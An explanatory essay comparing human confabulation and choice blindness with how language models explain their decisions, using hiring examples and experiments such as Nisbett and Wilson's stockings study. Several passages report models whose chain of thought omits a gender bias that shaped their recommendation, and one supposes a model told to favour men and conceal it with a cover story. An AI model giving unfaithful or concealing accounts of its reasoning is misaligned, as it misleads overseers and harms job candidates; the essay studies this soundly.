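# Human Confabulation and Choice Blindness as a Standard for Judging Whether Language Models Respond to Reasons

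## Responding to reasons and explaining oneself

Reason-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise considerations that count for or against something and to adjust belief or action to them. Philosophers have used the idea mainly to work out when a person is morally responsible for an action, but it now also features in arguments about language models. Sceptics point out that a model's answers can shift with irrelevant details, and that the reasons it gives can leave out what made the difference. People have the same faults. For instance, they confabulate, sincerely giving reasons that were not what moved them. Judging either people or models fairly requires knowing what responding to a reason involves and how it differs from explaining oneself.

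Suppose Ruth, a manager at an engineering firm, has two applications for one post. Daniel's file lists nine years' experience and no degree, and Helen's lists four years' experience and a master's degree. Ruth picks Daniel and sincerely tells a colleague that the post needs experience. But if the names on the files had been swapped, she would still have picked the man, and she would have explained that the post needs someone with a degree.

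Now suppose the firm gives the same two files to a language model. The model compares the two records in writing and recommends Daniel for his experience. The firm swaps the names and runs the model again. It still recommends Daniel, but its written reasoning now emphasizes his degree. The model doesn't mention sex in either run.

Both halves of the story have real counterparts. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) ran six studies in which people justified choices biased by gender or race by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their favourite had. Bias Interrupters' *Identifying Bias in Hiring Guide* (2022) summarises research in which people followed Ruth's exact pattern, choosing the man for his experience when he had more of it and for his education when he had more of that. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes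 an experiment that gave models identical résumés under different names. The direction of the bias varies. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test of ten models, including the now superseded GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, in which seven showed a significant bias against men in at least one industry. Changing the content of the résumés made little difference to the bias.

### Three senses of "reason"

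The question "What was the reason for choosing Daniel?" is ambiguous. It may ask for a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of an action or belief. Daniel's nine years of experience are a normative reason to hire him if the post calls for it, and Helen's degree is a normative reason to hire her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) explains that such reasons can compete and that one can outweigh another. The reasons in Ruth's two files are close to balanced, so something else could tip the choice.

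The question may instead ask for Ruth's motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acted. The encyclopedia gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, but a corrupt minister might be motivated instead by the fact that it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. A motivating reason can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, though she has been faithful.

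The question may instead ask for an explanatory cause, meaning anything that made a difference to what the agent did, whether or not the agent took it as a reason. This category is broader than the encyclopedia's "explanatory reasons" because it could include the order of the files on the desk. One can test for such a cause by changing the suspected factor, keeping everything else the same and checking whether the choice changes. In Ruth's case, sex is an explanatory cause because changing it changes the choice.

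Whether experience was Ruth's motivating reason is harder to settle. Perhaps she did act on it, and Daniel's sex made experience seem more important to her than it would have seemed in Helen's file. Or perhaps experience played no part, and she came up with it afterwards to explain her choice. Donald Davidson, cited in the encyclopedia, pointed out that someone can have two reasons for an action and act on only one of them. So Ruth's belief that experience is valuable does not prove that she acted on it. Sex may not qualify as a motivating reason at all. On an influential view, an agent's motivating reason must be something that she takes to favour the action, and Ruth would deny that being a man is a qualification.

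It is also harder to say whether a model acts for a reason, because most accounts require the agent at least to believe the consideration in question, and philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. An experimenter can still test for explanatory causes by swapping the names and counting the changed recommendations, without first deciding what, if anything, the model believes.

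Ruth's case contains two faults. Sex tipped her choice, which is a fault in how she responded to reasons. She then said that experience had decided it, which is a fault in her report. Either fault can occur alone. If the corrupt minister writes in her diary that she wants to help her husband's company, her report is accurate but her reason is still bad. A chess player might find the right move because she registered a weakness near the enemy king, but later wrongly credit a book she once read. So a false explanation does not by itself show that the speaker failed to respond to reasons.

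A correct choice also doesn't prove that someone responded to the reason for it. If experience really was the better qualification, Ruth did what the stronger reason favoured, but possibly by luck. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, argues that the agent's competence, her knowledge of how to respond, best explains the difference between acting in accordance with a reason and responding to it. A single choice is poor evidence of competence, so one has to ask what the agent would do in other cases.

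### Fischer and Ravizza's test

Most later work starts from the account Fischer and Ravizza (1998) give in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*. They wanted to know what kind of control over an action makes a person responsible for it. Their test applies to the "mechanism" that led to the action, which Fischer (2010) explains in *Precis of My Way* as roughly the "way" the action came about. Ordinary deliberation is one mechanism, and direct electrical stimulation of the brain is another. To apply the test, we hold the mechanism fixed, change the reasons, and consider whether the agent would then choose and act differently.

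The test has two parts: receptivity, the ability to recognise what reasons there are, and reactivity, the ability to choose and act in accordance with those reasons. A smoker who knows why she should stop but lights another cigarette has a problem with reactivity.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, illustrate the account with a person who buys a $50 concert ticket. They ask whether the same person, deciding in the same way, would have seen that $5 million was too much. The table extends their example to three invented buyers, each of whom has sufficient reason to refuse any price above $200.

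| Price | Strongly responsive buyer | Buyer who is only weakly responsive | Moderately responsive buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Sees it is too much, declines | Does not see it, buys | Sees it is too much, buys anyway |
| $5 million | Sees it is too much, declines | Sees it is too much, declines | Sees it is too much, declines |
| $6 million | Sees it is too much, declines | Does not see it, buys | Sees it is too much, declines |

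Strong responsiveness requires that whenever the mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises the reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice. Fischer and Ravizza think this is too strict a condition for moral responsibility. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper on their theory, gives the example of a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist, but steals anyway. He is plainly to blame even though he is not strongly responsive.

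An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if there is at least one possible case in which it has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises that reason and does otherwise because of it. This condition is too weak. The buyer in the middle column meets it by refusing to pay $5 million, but someone who refuses to pay $5 million and would happily pay $6 million does not understand what a price is.

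Moderate responsiveness combines a demanding standard of receptivity with a lax standard of reactivity. The agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral, so the buyer in the last column would also have to see that a ticket's being stolen is a reason not to buy it. To decide whether a pattern is understandable, Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who knows the agent's values and beliefs and asks about one hypothetical case after another. Reactivity requires only one case in which the agent would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise, because they hold that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that an agent who can act on one such reason can act on any.

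Many critics reject that last claim. *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) keeps the structure of the account but adds degrees to it. Its example is Marcia, who is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport. She would have left her flat for a million dollars, or if it had caught fire, so she meets the requirement for reactivity. But she would have had sufficient reason to move her only in situations very different from her actual one, and Coates and Swenson think this makes her less responsible than someone who stayed in to watch a film.

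Todd and Tognazzini's own objection fits Ruth's case most closely. They describe Tony, who can recognise everybody's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He looks moderately responsive to reasons across the whole range of cases, even though he is blind to this one. Ruth may have a similar blind spot. She would reject a candidate with a forged reference or no relevant skills, and her judgements over most pairs of files would satisfy any interviewer, but the gap appears when a man and a woman are closely matched. As one remedy, Todd and Tognazzini consider also requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present.

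People in Ruth's position may well have that ability. In the three studies of *Constructed Criteria*, participants redefined a job's requirements to fit the credentials of a candidate of the preferred sex. When they committed to hiring criteria before learning the candidates' sex, the discrimination disappeared. That suggests they could weigh credentials properly but the circumstances of the choice kept them from doing so. It also means a failure in one set-up is weak evidence about what someone can do in another.

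Fischer and Ravizza hold that moral responsibility also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own, which rules out hypnosis and secret manipulation. One can leave that condition aside when asking only whether a person or a model responds to reasons.

### Language models and their explanations

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple numerical units whose connections change in strength during training. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages of training. First, the network processes an enormous body of text and learns to estimate the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given all the tokens before it: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on replies that people have ranked, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. To write,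 the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from this that a model only predicts tokens. Finding out what a system can do after training requires experiments, because that is a separate question from what it learned from.

Fischer and Ravizza's range of possible cases suits such experiments well. With a person, much of the range stays hypothetical, because Ruth will remember the files the second time she sees them. An experimenter can give a model the same files a thousand times in fresh sessions, changing only the name, the years of experience, or the requirements of the post.

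What the results would prove is disputed. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies Fischer and Ravizza's account to language models, holds that weak responsiveness is sufficient, and concludes that current models arguably show some responsiveness already. This conclusion is modest, because Fischer and Ravizza found weak responsiveness insufficient for moral responsibility. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that reasons guide a model's outputs at all. In his view, a model only maps inputs to probable outputs, and any meaning its text seems to have is borrowed from people. Keshet and a defender of *Against Coercion* could agree on what a model would recommend about Daniel and Helen in every case, but they would still disagree about whether an orderly pattern of recommendations amounts to recognising a reason.

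Many models, including the one in the invented case, now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers train models to do this because it helps, especially with problems that take several sequential steps. A chain of thought resembles the notes a person makes while working through a proof, where each line feeds into the next. Millière and Buckner caution that the resemblance may mislead. In some experiments, the logical validity of the working had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was correct, and models sometimes did better after training on invalid or nonsensical working.

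The term "faithfulness" applies to the explanation alone, and means the degree to which a stated explanation matches what produced the answer. A faithful explanation can be a terrible justification. For example, "the team would prefer a man, so Daniel" might be fully faithful. In the invented case, "the post needs experience" is a respectable justification but an unfaithful explanation, though perhaps not wholly so. If the model would have passed over a Daniel with no experience and no degree, his record contributed to the choice, and the explanation is incomplete rather than entirely false.

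*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) presents a method for finding influences that a chain of thought omits, and applies it to hiring, loans and university admissions. The method compares pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as the candidate's gender, and identifies the pairs in which the decision changes. It then tests whether the changes run in one direction more often than expected by chance. The influence counts as unverbalised only if the chain of thought rarely mentions it in those pairs. In some of the hiring results, gender had a significant effect but the model mentioned it, so the method did not count it as a hidden bias. In these cases the model responded badly to the candidates' qualifications but was still open about the influence of gender.

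Ruth was not open about it, because she did not know. Her explanation would fail the same test, and presumably many of the people Norton and colleagues studied would fail it too. Nobody concludes that Ruth cannot respond to reasons. When critics cite a model's errors as proof that it cannot reason, others often reply that humans make similar errors and still count as reasoners. If ordinary humans fail a test, it is an open question what a model's failure on it shows.

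## Confabulation: giving reasons that were not what moved one

Ruth told her colleague that the post needed experience, and she meant it. If she only came up with that reason after making her choice, she confabulated. A person confabulates when she sincerely gives a reason or explanation that lacks the grounding she presents it as having. When someone says why she made a choice, her listeners assume that she knows, because the choice was hers. A confabulator doesn't realize that she doesn't know. Her explanation may still be true, as a guess can be.

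A lie, unlike a confabulation, is meant to deceive. Ruth would have been lying if she had known that she wanted a man and talked about experience to hide it. A simple error need not concern the speaker's own reasons. If Ruth had misread Helen's file and thought it listed one year of experience, she would have been wrong about Helen but could still have been right that experience decided her choice. Rationalising with a motive is harder to separate from confabulation, because people often do it sincerely. If Daniel were Ruth's nephew, she would have a stake in his being the better candidate and might talk herself into valuing whatever he had. A confabulator needs no such stake, and people confabulate even about stockings and detergent.

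Neurologists first used the word "confabulation" for patients with memory disorders, such as Korsakoff's syndrome, who fill the gaps with invented events and believe them. The neuropsychologist Morris Moscovitch described a 61-year-old man who had been married for over thirty years and had four grown-up children. The man said he had been married for about four months. When the interviewer brought up the children, he explained that they were adopted, which was untrue.

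Healthy people also confabulate in everyday life, usually when someone asks why they chose, believe or feel something. This everyday kind is the relevant comparison for language models, because critics complain that models misstate what produced their answers.

### The split-brain studies

Some of the most famous evidence comes from people whose surgeons treated their severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. After the surgery, what these patients see to the left of where they are looking reaches only the right hemisphere, and what they see to the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people.

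In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When asked why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this explanation, had not received the image of the snowy scene. In similar tests, experimenters flashed the instruction "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere, and he got up and said he was going to get a drink.

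Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constructs an explanation from whatever information reaches it. The experimenters knew why the left hand chose the shovel because they had supplied the reason themselves, which is an unusual strength of the studies. But the experimenters had also kept that reason from reaching the part of the brain that had to explain the choice. P.S.'s case shows that people can explain an action fluently without the relevant information, but not how often people with intact brains lack it.

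Gazzaniga thinks everyone is in much the same position. He gives the example of jumping back from a snake before he was conscious of seeing it, then explaining that he jumped because he saw a snake. Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, objects that a reflex like this may not be done for any reason, so we can learn little from it about actions done for a reason.

### Nisbett and Wilson's experiments

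*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports the classic studies of healthy people. In one, presented as a consumer survey, the two psychologists laid out four pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they cited features such as the knit, weave and sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they found the question strange.

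Nisbett and Wilson made this finding by accident while trying, unsuccessfully, to influence people by changing how the garments smelled. They found a similar preference for items on the right when they asked 378 people about four nightgowns, though the nightgowns differed from one another.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt a particular answer later. For example, the psychologists expected students who had learned "ocean–moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Eight cues of this kind raised the average frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it or that they liked the box.

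Some of those explanations may have been correct. If 10% of students would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it after learning the word pairs didn't need them, but the results don't show which half. One student may really have thought of Tide because his mother used it. But anyone who said that one pair of stockings had a better weave was wrong, because all four pairs had the same weave.

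Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and Maier asked people to tie them together in as many ways as they could. Most people missed one solution. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. They then typically took less than 45 seconds to tie a weight to a cord, swing it like a pendulum and catch it while holding the other cord. Most said that the idea had just come to them. One participant, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Slightly less than a third mentioned the hint under persistent questioning.

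Even that third may not have remembered being helped. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. This is better evidence of confabulation than the detergent study, because people named a specific cause that Maier had found ineffective.

People can also reverse cause and effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed people an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him act rigid and distrustful. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Those who saw the cold version denied that disliking him had affected these ratings, and said instead that these three traits had made them dislike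 him.

People are no better at spotting what had no influence on them. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

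### Explaining oneself as an observer would

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people rarely find the causes of their judgements by looking inward. They ask themselves, in effect, what would plausibly cause such a response. If a man says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there, he may simply have consulted a general theory of why people enjoy parties, then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. Such theories are often right, so people's explanations are often right too. They fail when the real cause seems implausible, and an object's position on a table seems a very implausible reason to like it.

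If this is correct, an observer who knows only the outline of the situation should explain a person's judgement about as well as the person herself. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction with a task much like Ruth's. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women judged the applicant and then said how each detail had influenced them. Observers who had never seen the file guessed how such details would influence someone's judgement.

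The table shows how closely the women's explanations matched the observers' guesses and the measured effects. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no match.

| Judgement of the applicant | Women's explanations and observers' guesses | Women's explanations and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

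The women explained their judgements of intelligence very accurately, but so did the observers, whose guesses correlated .98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson think this is because everyone in a culture learns what is supposed to count as a sign of intelligence. For the other three judgements, the women and the observers gave similar explanations, but these were wrong.

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses in their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, although their own predictions about what would influence people proved no better than the participants' explanations. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. They also allowed that people might do better if someone interrupted them in the middle of a judgement and coached them to pay attention to it.

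### What the critics dispute

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have accepted findings like these too readily. They set four conditions for a fair test of whether someone is aware of an influence. The test should be reliable, meaning that things like embarrassment don't distort the answers. It should be relevant, asking only about information that bears on the decision. It should be immediate, given during the decision or as soon as possible after it. And it should be sensitive, giving people the same cues when they report on the decision as they had when they made it.

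Newell and Shanks argue that the stockings experiment fails the test of relevance, and they credit the argument to an earlier paper by Smith and Miller. Shoppers tend to look at items one after another, usually from left to right. Suppose that each shopper followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last, prefer this one". Because the stockings were identical, she would prefer each pair to the one before and end up choosing the rightmost, without position entering into her thinking. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, a choice that nobody would say was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

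They distinguish between a distal cause, which lies further back, and a proximal cause, which triggers the decision. If your mother once told you that spinach is a good source of iron, you may now order it because you believe it's healthy, and you can give that belief as your reason even if you have forgotten the conversation. In the same way, position would be a distal cause, and the shopper's judgement of quality would be the proximal one.

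The objection is a serious one, but the rule is a conjecture, since nobody asked the shoppers how they had compared the pairs. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggested something similar, that people might have carried over the habit of shopping around before choosing. Even if the shoppers did follow the rule, their explanations were only partly right. A shopper who followed it was right to say that she had been judging quality. But she would have taken the last pair because it was no worse than the others, so if she then said that its knit was better, she claimed more than any comparison could have shown her.

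A distal cause can also be the one that matters. It makes no difference to anyone if a tenant chose a flat partly because she saw it on Thursday. But Ruth's employer would want to know that a candidate's sex had made his experience look more important to her, even if his experience was the proximal cause of her decision. Her honest account of her thinking would not reveal the influence of his sex.

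Antony (2014), in *Degraded conditions*, a reply to Newell and Shanks, argues that the shoppers had no good reason to prefer one pair, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. She compares drawing conclusions about introspection from such a case to testing colour vision in the dark. Introspection could be highly reliable when people do have reasons, but this is hard to test because the experimenter would need to know independently what someone's reason was.

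Her argument weakens the stockings experiment more than the study of the job applicant. The women who read the applicant's file had plenty of relevant information, but they were still wrong about what had shaped three of their four judgements. They may have been right about their reasons and wrong only about how much each detail had moved their ratings, which is harder to know.

The comparison with observers is open to doubt too. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that similarity between participants' and observers' explanations is a confounded test of whether participants have access to their own thinking. For example, a woman who burns her hand on a stove will say that it was hot, and so will everyone watching, but only the observers had to infer it. Newell and Shanks add that in later research people did have an advantage over observers. Even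 in older studies, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could report with some accuracy how they weighed different factors, though Nisbett and Wilson attributed this to their training.

Newell and Shanks concluded that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Other psychologists found this conclusion too strong. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that such evidence is only as good as the measure of awareness behind it, but thought the review had understated the evidence. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) worried that unwary readers would conclude that unconscious influences don't exist.

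The shoppers were mistaken about the stockings and didn't realise that the arrangement had affected their choice. It is less clear whether they were mistaken about their reasons, and philosophers still disagree about this. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that introspection could be expected to reveal only the process.

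### What a "why" answer claims

Sandis argues that much of the research on confabulation confuses people's reasons with the causes of their behaviour. People act on considerations, which he calls "agential reasons" and which correspond to the motivating reasons defined earlier. A person's mood or upbringing may explain why a consideration struck them as a good reason, but that doesn't make the mood or upbringing their reason.

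He imagines a Professor Moody, who believes he grades essays purely on merit but whose moods affect what he sees in them. In one mood, he finds a reference to Julio Iglesias pedestrian and marks the essay down. In another, he might have found the same reference imaginative. His mood explains why the reference seemed pedestrian, but his reason for marking the essay down was that the reference seemed pedestrian.

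The English word "reason" can mean either why something happened or a person's reason for doing it, so the two are easy to confuse. BSE can be the reason for a cow's death, but it would be absurd to call it the cow's reason for dying. Similarly, position could be the reason why a shopper chose the fourth pair without being her reason for choosing it. Sandis complains that Wilson and Nisbett, in a second paper about the experiment, constantly switch between asking about reasons and asking about influences.

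He thinks the last pair's position led shoppers to see it as smoother or better made, and that they chose it because it seemed so. If so, they were wrong about the stockings but gave their real reason for choosing them. He says the same about Frank, who hires Arno over Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Frank holds this false belief because of a bias against women that he doesn't know he has, but the belief is still his reason for hiring Arno. By the same argument, Ruth may have told her colleague the truth.

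Whether Sandis is right about the shoppers depends on when they formed their beliefs. The fourth pair's apparent smoothness could have been a shopper's reason if the pair seemed smoother to her before she chose it, but not if it seemed smoother only when the interviewer asked afterwards. In the stockings experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked for explanations only after people had chosen, and didn't measure what they believed beforehand. The results therefore fit both possibilities, although Sandis claims that they confirm his account.

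An experimenter could partly test Sandis's account by telling shoppers in advance that the four pairs were identical and asking them to take one. If they still favoured the right just as strongly, the effect would not require a belief about quality. If the preference disappeared, the account would be much more plausible.

Sandis accepts that people confabulate when they had no reason. He mentions people acting under hypnosis and patients with Korsakoff's syndrome. He thinks people may also be confabulating when experimenters secretly swap their choice for another and they explain the one they never made.

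Sandis and his opponents both treat the shopper's answer as a report on what led to her choice. On another philosophical view, confabulators are mainly trying to justify themselves. When the shopper says that the fourth pair is sheerer, she is arguing that it was the right one to pick. This explains why people so firmly deny that a pair's position influenced them. Position could easily have caused the choice, but it doesn't show that the choice was a good one.

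Moscovitch's patient fits this view well. He can't have come to believe he had been married for four months because his children were adopted. He defended the belief against an objection by saying they were adopted. How people react when a reason turns out to be bad also matters. A man who went out for milk because he thought he had none can find a full bottle in the fridge and still say truthfully why he went. If he were defending the trip, he would need a new reason. People who can't support a moral verdict often look for new reasons, dropping each one as it fails, which suggests that they are defending the verdict rather than reporting how they reached it.

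The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber hold that reasoning evolved largely to persuade others. On this view, confabulation comes from the ability to produce arguments, and someone who can always give a reason looks reliable. That would explain why people confabulate when they could just say they don't know.

The stockings experiment is a poor test of this idea, however, because of how the interviewer phrased his questions. He asked shoppers which pair was the best quality and then asked why, which invited them to defend a judgment about quality. Someone who answered "because it was on the right" would have seemed to misunderstand the question, so the shoppers may have offered justifications simply because he had asked for them.

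A justification can also report what led to a choice. When Ruth tells her colleague that she chose Daniel for his experience, he will reasonably take her to mean both that experience is a good qualification for the post and that it decided her choice. Her wish to justify the choice doesn't excuse her if the second claim is false, but it is a reason for experimenters to settle which claim they are testing before they count an answer as a failure.

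### When a model confabulates

People use "confabulation" for two things that language models do. One is making up facts, such as a court case that never happened, which is more often called hallucination. This resembles clinical confabulation, because the model produces fluent text where information is missing. The other is explaining an answer in a way that doesn't match what produced it, as the shoppers may have done. Readers can expose an invented court case by looking it up, but exposing a false explanation takes an experiment, such as swapping the names on the files.

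A model that invents court cases may be a bad source of information, but that alone is little evidence of how it responds to reasons. The rest of the comparison with human confabulation is about explanations.

Even then, the definition requires sincerity, and a sincere speaker believes what she says. Anyone who denies that language models have beliefs will therefore deny that they can confabulate in the full sense. For most purposes, it may be enough that the explanation isn't part of an attempt to mislead. Suppose a firm instructs its model to favour men and to keep quiet about it. If the model then recommends Daniel "for his experience", the explanation is a cover story. If neither the instructions nor the training encouraged the model to hide anything, and it gives the same explanation whether or not it has been told that someone will check, "confabulation" is a fairer description. Researchers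 who can't tell whether an explanation is a cover story or a confabulation can call it unfaithful, which implies nothing about intentions.

The timing of an explanation matters for models as it did for the shoppers. The closest parallel to the shoppers' explanations is one that a model writes after its answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and may help to produce it. Daniel's name might lead the model to write that experience matters most, and the model might then recommend him because of what it wrote. The chain of thought would omit the name's influence, but experience would still have contributed to the recommendation, much as typing speed did for Frank. If the name alone determined the recommendation and the written comparison had no effect, the model would be more like P.S. explaining the shovel. An experimenter can try to distinguish these cases by altering the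 chain of thought and checking whether the recommendation changes.

A correct explanation isn't proof of self-knowledge either. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that a report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers given a general description of the situation. The same standard suits language models, because they learn from vast numbers of human explanations and can write what a person would probably say in a given case. A model that correctly says it chose Daniel for his experience may only be giving the reason a person would probably give. To show that it has some access to how it reached its answer, it would have to explain its own recommendations more accurately than another model could from the same files.

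## Choice blindness: defending a choice one did not make

Suppose Ruth picks Daniel. A colleague takes his file from her, hands her Helen's instead and asks why she chose this one. Ruth doesn't notice the switch and replies that the post needs someone with a master's degree. Choice blindness is the failure to notice that the option presented as one's own choice is not the one chosen. People who show it often give reasons for the option they didn't choose, as Ruth does.

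Nisbett and Wilson knew that the position of the stockings had influenced their shoppers as a group, but they couldn't check what had moved any one of them. With a switch like this, an experimenter can rule out a reason that one person gives. The colleague knows that Ruth picked Daniel, so if she gives a reason that fits only Helen's file, the colleague can tell that it isn't why she picked him.

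### The face experiment

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to make the switch. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card showing the other face behind each photograph. The participant pointed to the face she preferred. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. About two seconds after losing sight of the face she had chosen, the participant picked up a photograph of the one she had rejected and explained why she had chosen it.

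The swaps came in the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. For comparison, the psychologists also asked people to explain their choices on three pairs that were not swapped. They excluded two people who saw how the trick worked when the experimenter fumbled it. That left 118 people and 354 swaps.

In 46 of the 354 cases (13%), participants gave some sign at the time that something was wrong. The psychologists then interviewed them, asking more and more pointed questions before revealing the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed had the chance to try to pick out the swapped photographs. Counting every correct pick, even by people who also picked wrong ones, brought the total to 26%. If the interview had stopped after asking whether anything had seemed odd, it would have added only one detection.

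People could look at the faces for two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked. Those with unlimited time noticed more swaps, but even with dissimilar faces they caught no more than 27% at the time. The interviewers described the experiment as hypothetical to everyone who had not yet voiced suspicion. Of the people who had missed every swap, 84% believed they would have noticed the swaps.

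Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap then compared the two sets. People explained choosing a face they had rejected with as much detail, feeling and confidence as one they had chosen. After a swap, they were no more likely to laugh or to have nothing to say. They questioned their own motives more often, but only in 5% of cases.

Some of the explanations could not have been about the original choice. *Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) mentions people who said they liked the earrings when the woman they had picked wore none. Other explanations could only have been about the original choice, such as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile. Many explanations, such as that the woman had a nice face, fitted either photograph. The experiment therefore shows that some people confabulated, but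 not how many.

### Jam, tea and moral opinions

Faces are hard to describe, and participants had little reason to care which one they picked. *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) tested whether people would notice a swap in a more familiar setting. The experimenters set up a stall in a Swedish supermarket and invited 180 shoppers to compare a pair of jams and a pair of teas. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with one variety in each half. After the shopper chose a favourite, one experimenter talked to her while the other turned both jars upside down. When she sampled from her chosen jar again and explained why she preferred it, she was tasting or smelling the variety she had rejected. The experimenters did this once per shopper, with either the jams or the teas.

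About 14% of shoppers objected straight away, and another 6% or 7% claimed at the end that they had noticed. The total rose to about a third when the psychologists also counted shoppers who remarked that the sample seemed stronger, weaker or sweeter the second time without realising that it was a different product. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, shoppers caught fewer than half of the swaps by this generous count.

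Shoppers who had missed a swap rated the two samples as easy to distinguish, as did those who had met no swap, with averages of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. This suggests that shoppers did not miss swaps because they were unable to tell the products apart. Those who missed a swap were also no less confident in their choice. Hall and colleagues took these ratings as evidence that shoppers were not privately suspicious, since suspicion should have affected the ratings. They added that nobody finds it awkward to say that a second spoonful of jam tastes different.

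*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) extended the work on jam to moral opinions. Participants filled in a paper questionnaire about moral principles and dilemmas then in the news. The form was rigged so that, moments later, two of their answers appeared reversed. Participants missed most of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the position they had just rejected. The study reports that 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, so nearly a third caught both.

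### People who rate a model's replies

Developers train language models on choices much like these, in which paid annotators read two replies and mark the better one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of replies each. After four of the choices, the next page showed the rejected reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. The worker could not look back at the pair. Wu also tried swaps on fifteen language models.

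Workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). One worker had preferred a reply that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with the planet Venus. The reply swapped in for it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and as the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The worker praised this reply as specific and accurate, and cited the part about brightness.

That worker plainly confabulated, but most cases were less clear. Of the 200 justifications Wu sorted, 42 (21%) drew on the swapped reply, 69 (34.5%) drew on the reply the worker had originally chosen, and 71 (35.5%) were too vague to trace to either. One worker in the second group, for example, praised a reply for going into detail on what Columbus wanted to do, which was true of the reply she had chosen but not of the one on her screen.

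Workers who did not report a swap were therefore more likely to give reasons that fit the reply they had chosen than reasons that fit the one they were shown. Wu thinks they remembered their choice but could not say that anything had changed. A simpler possibility is that they remembered why they had chosen a reply and typed that without rereading the text.

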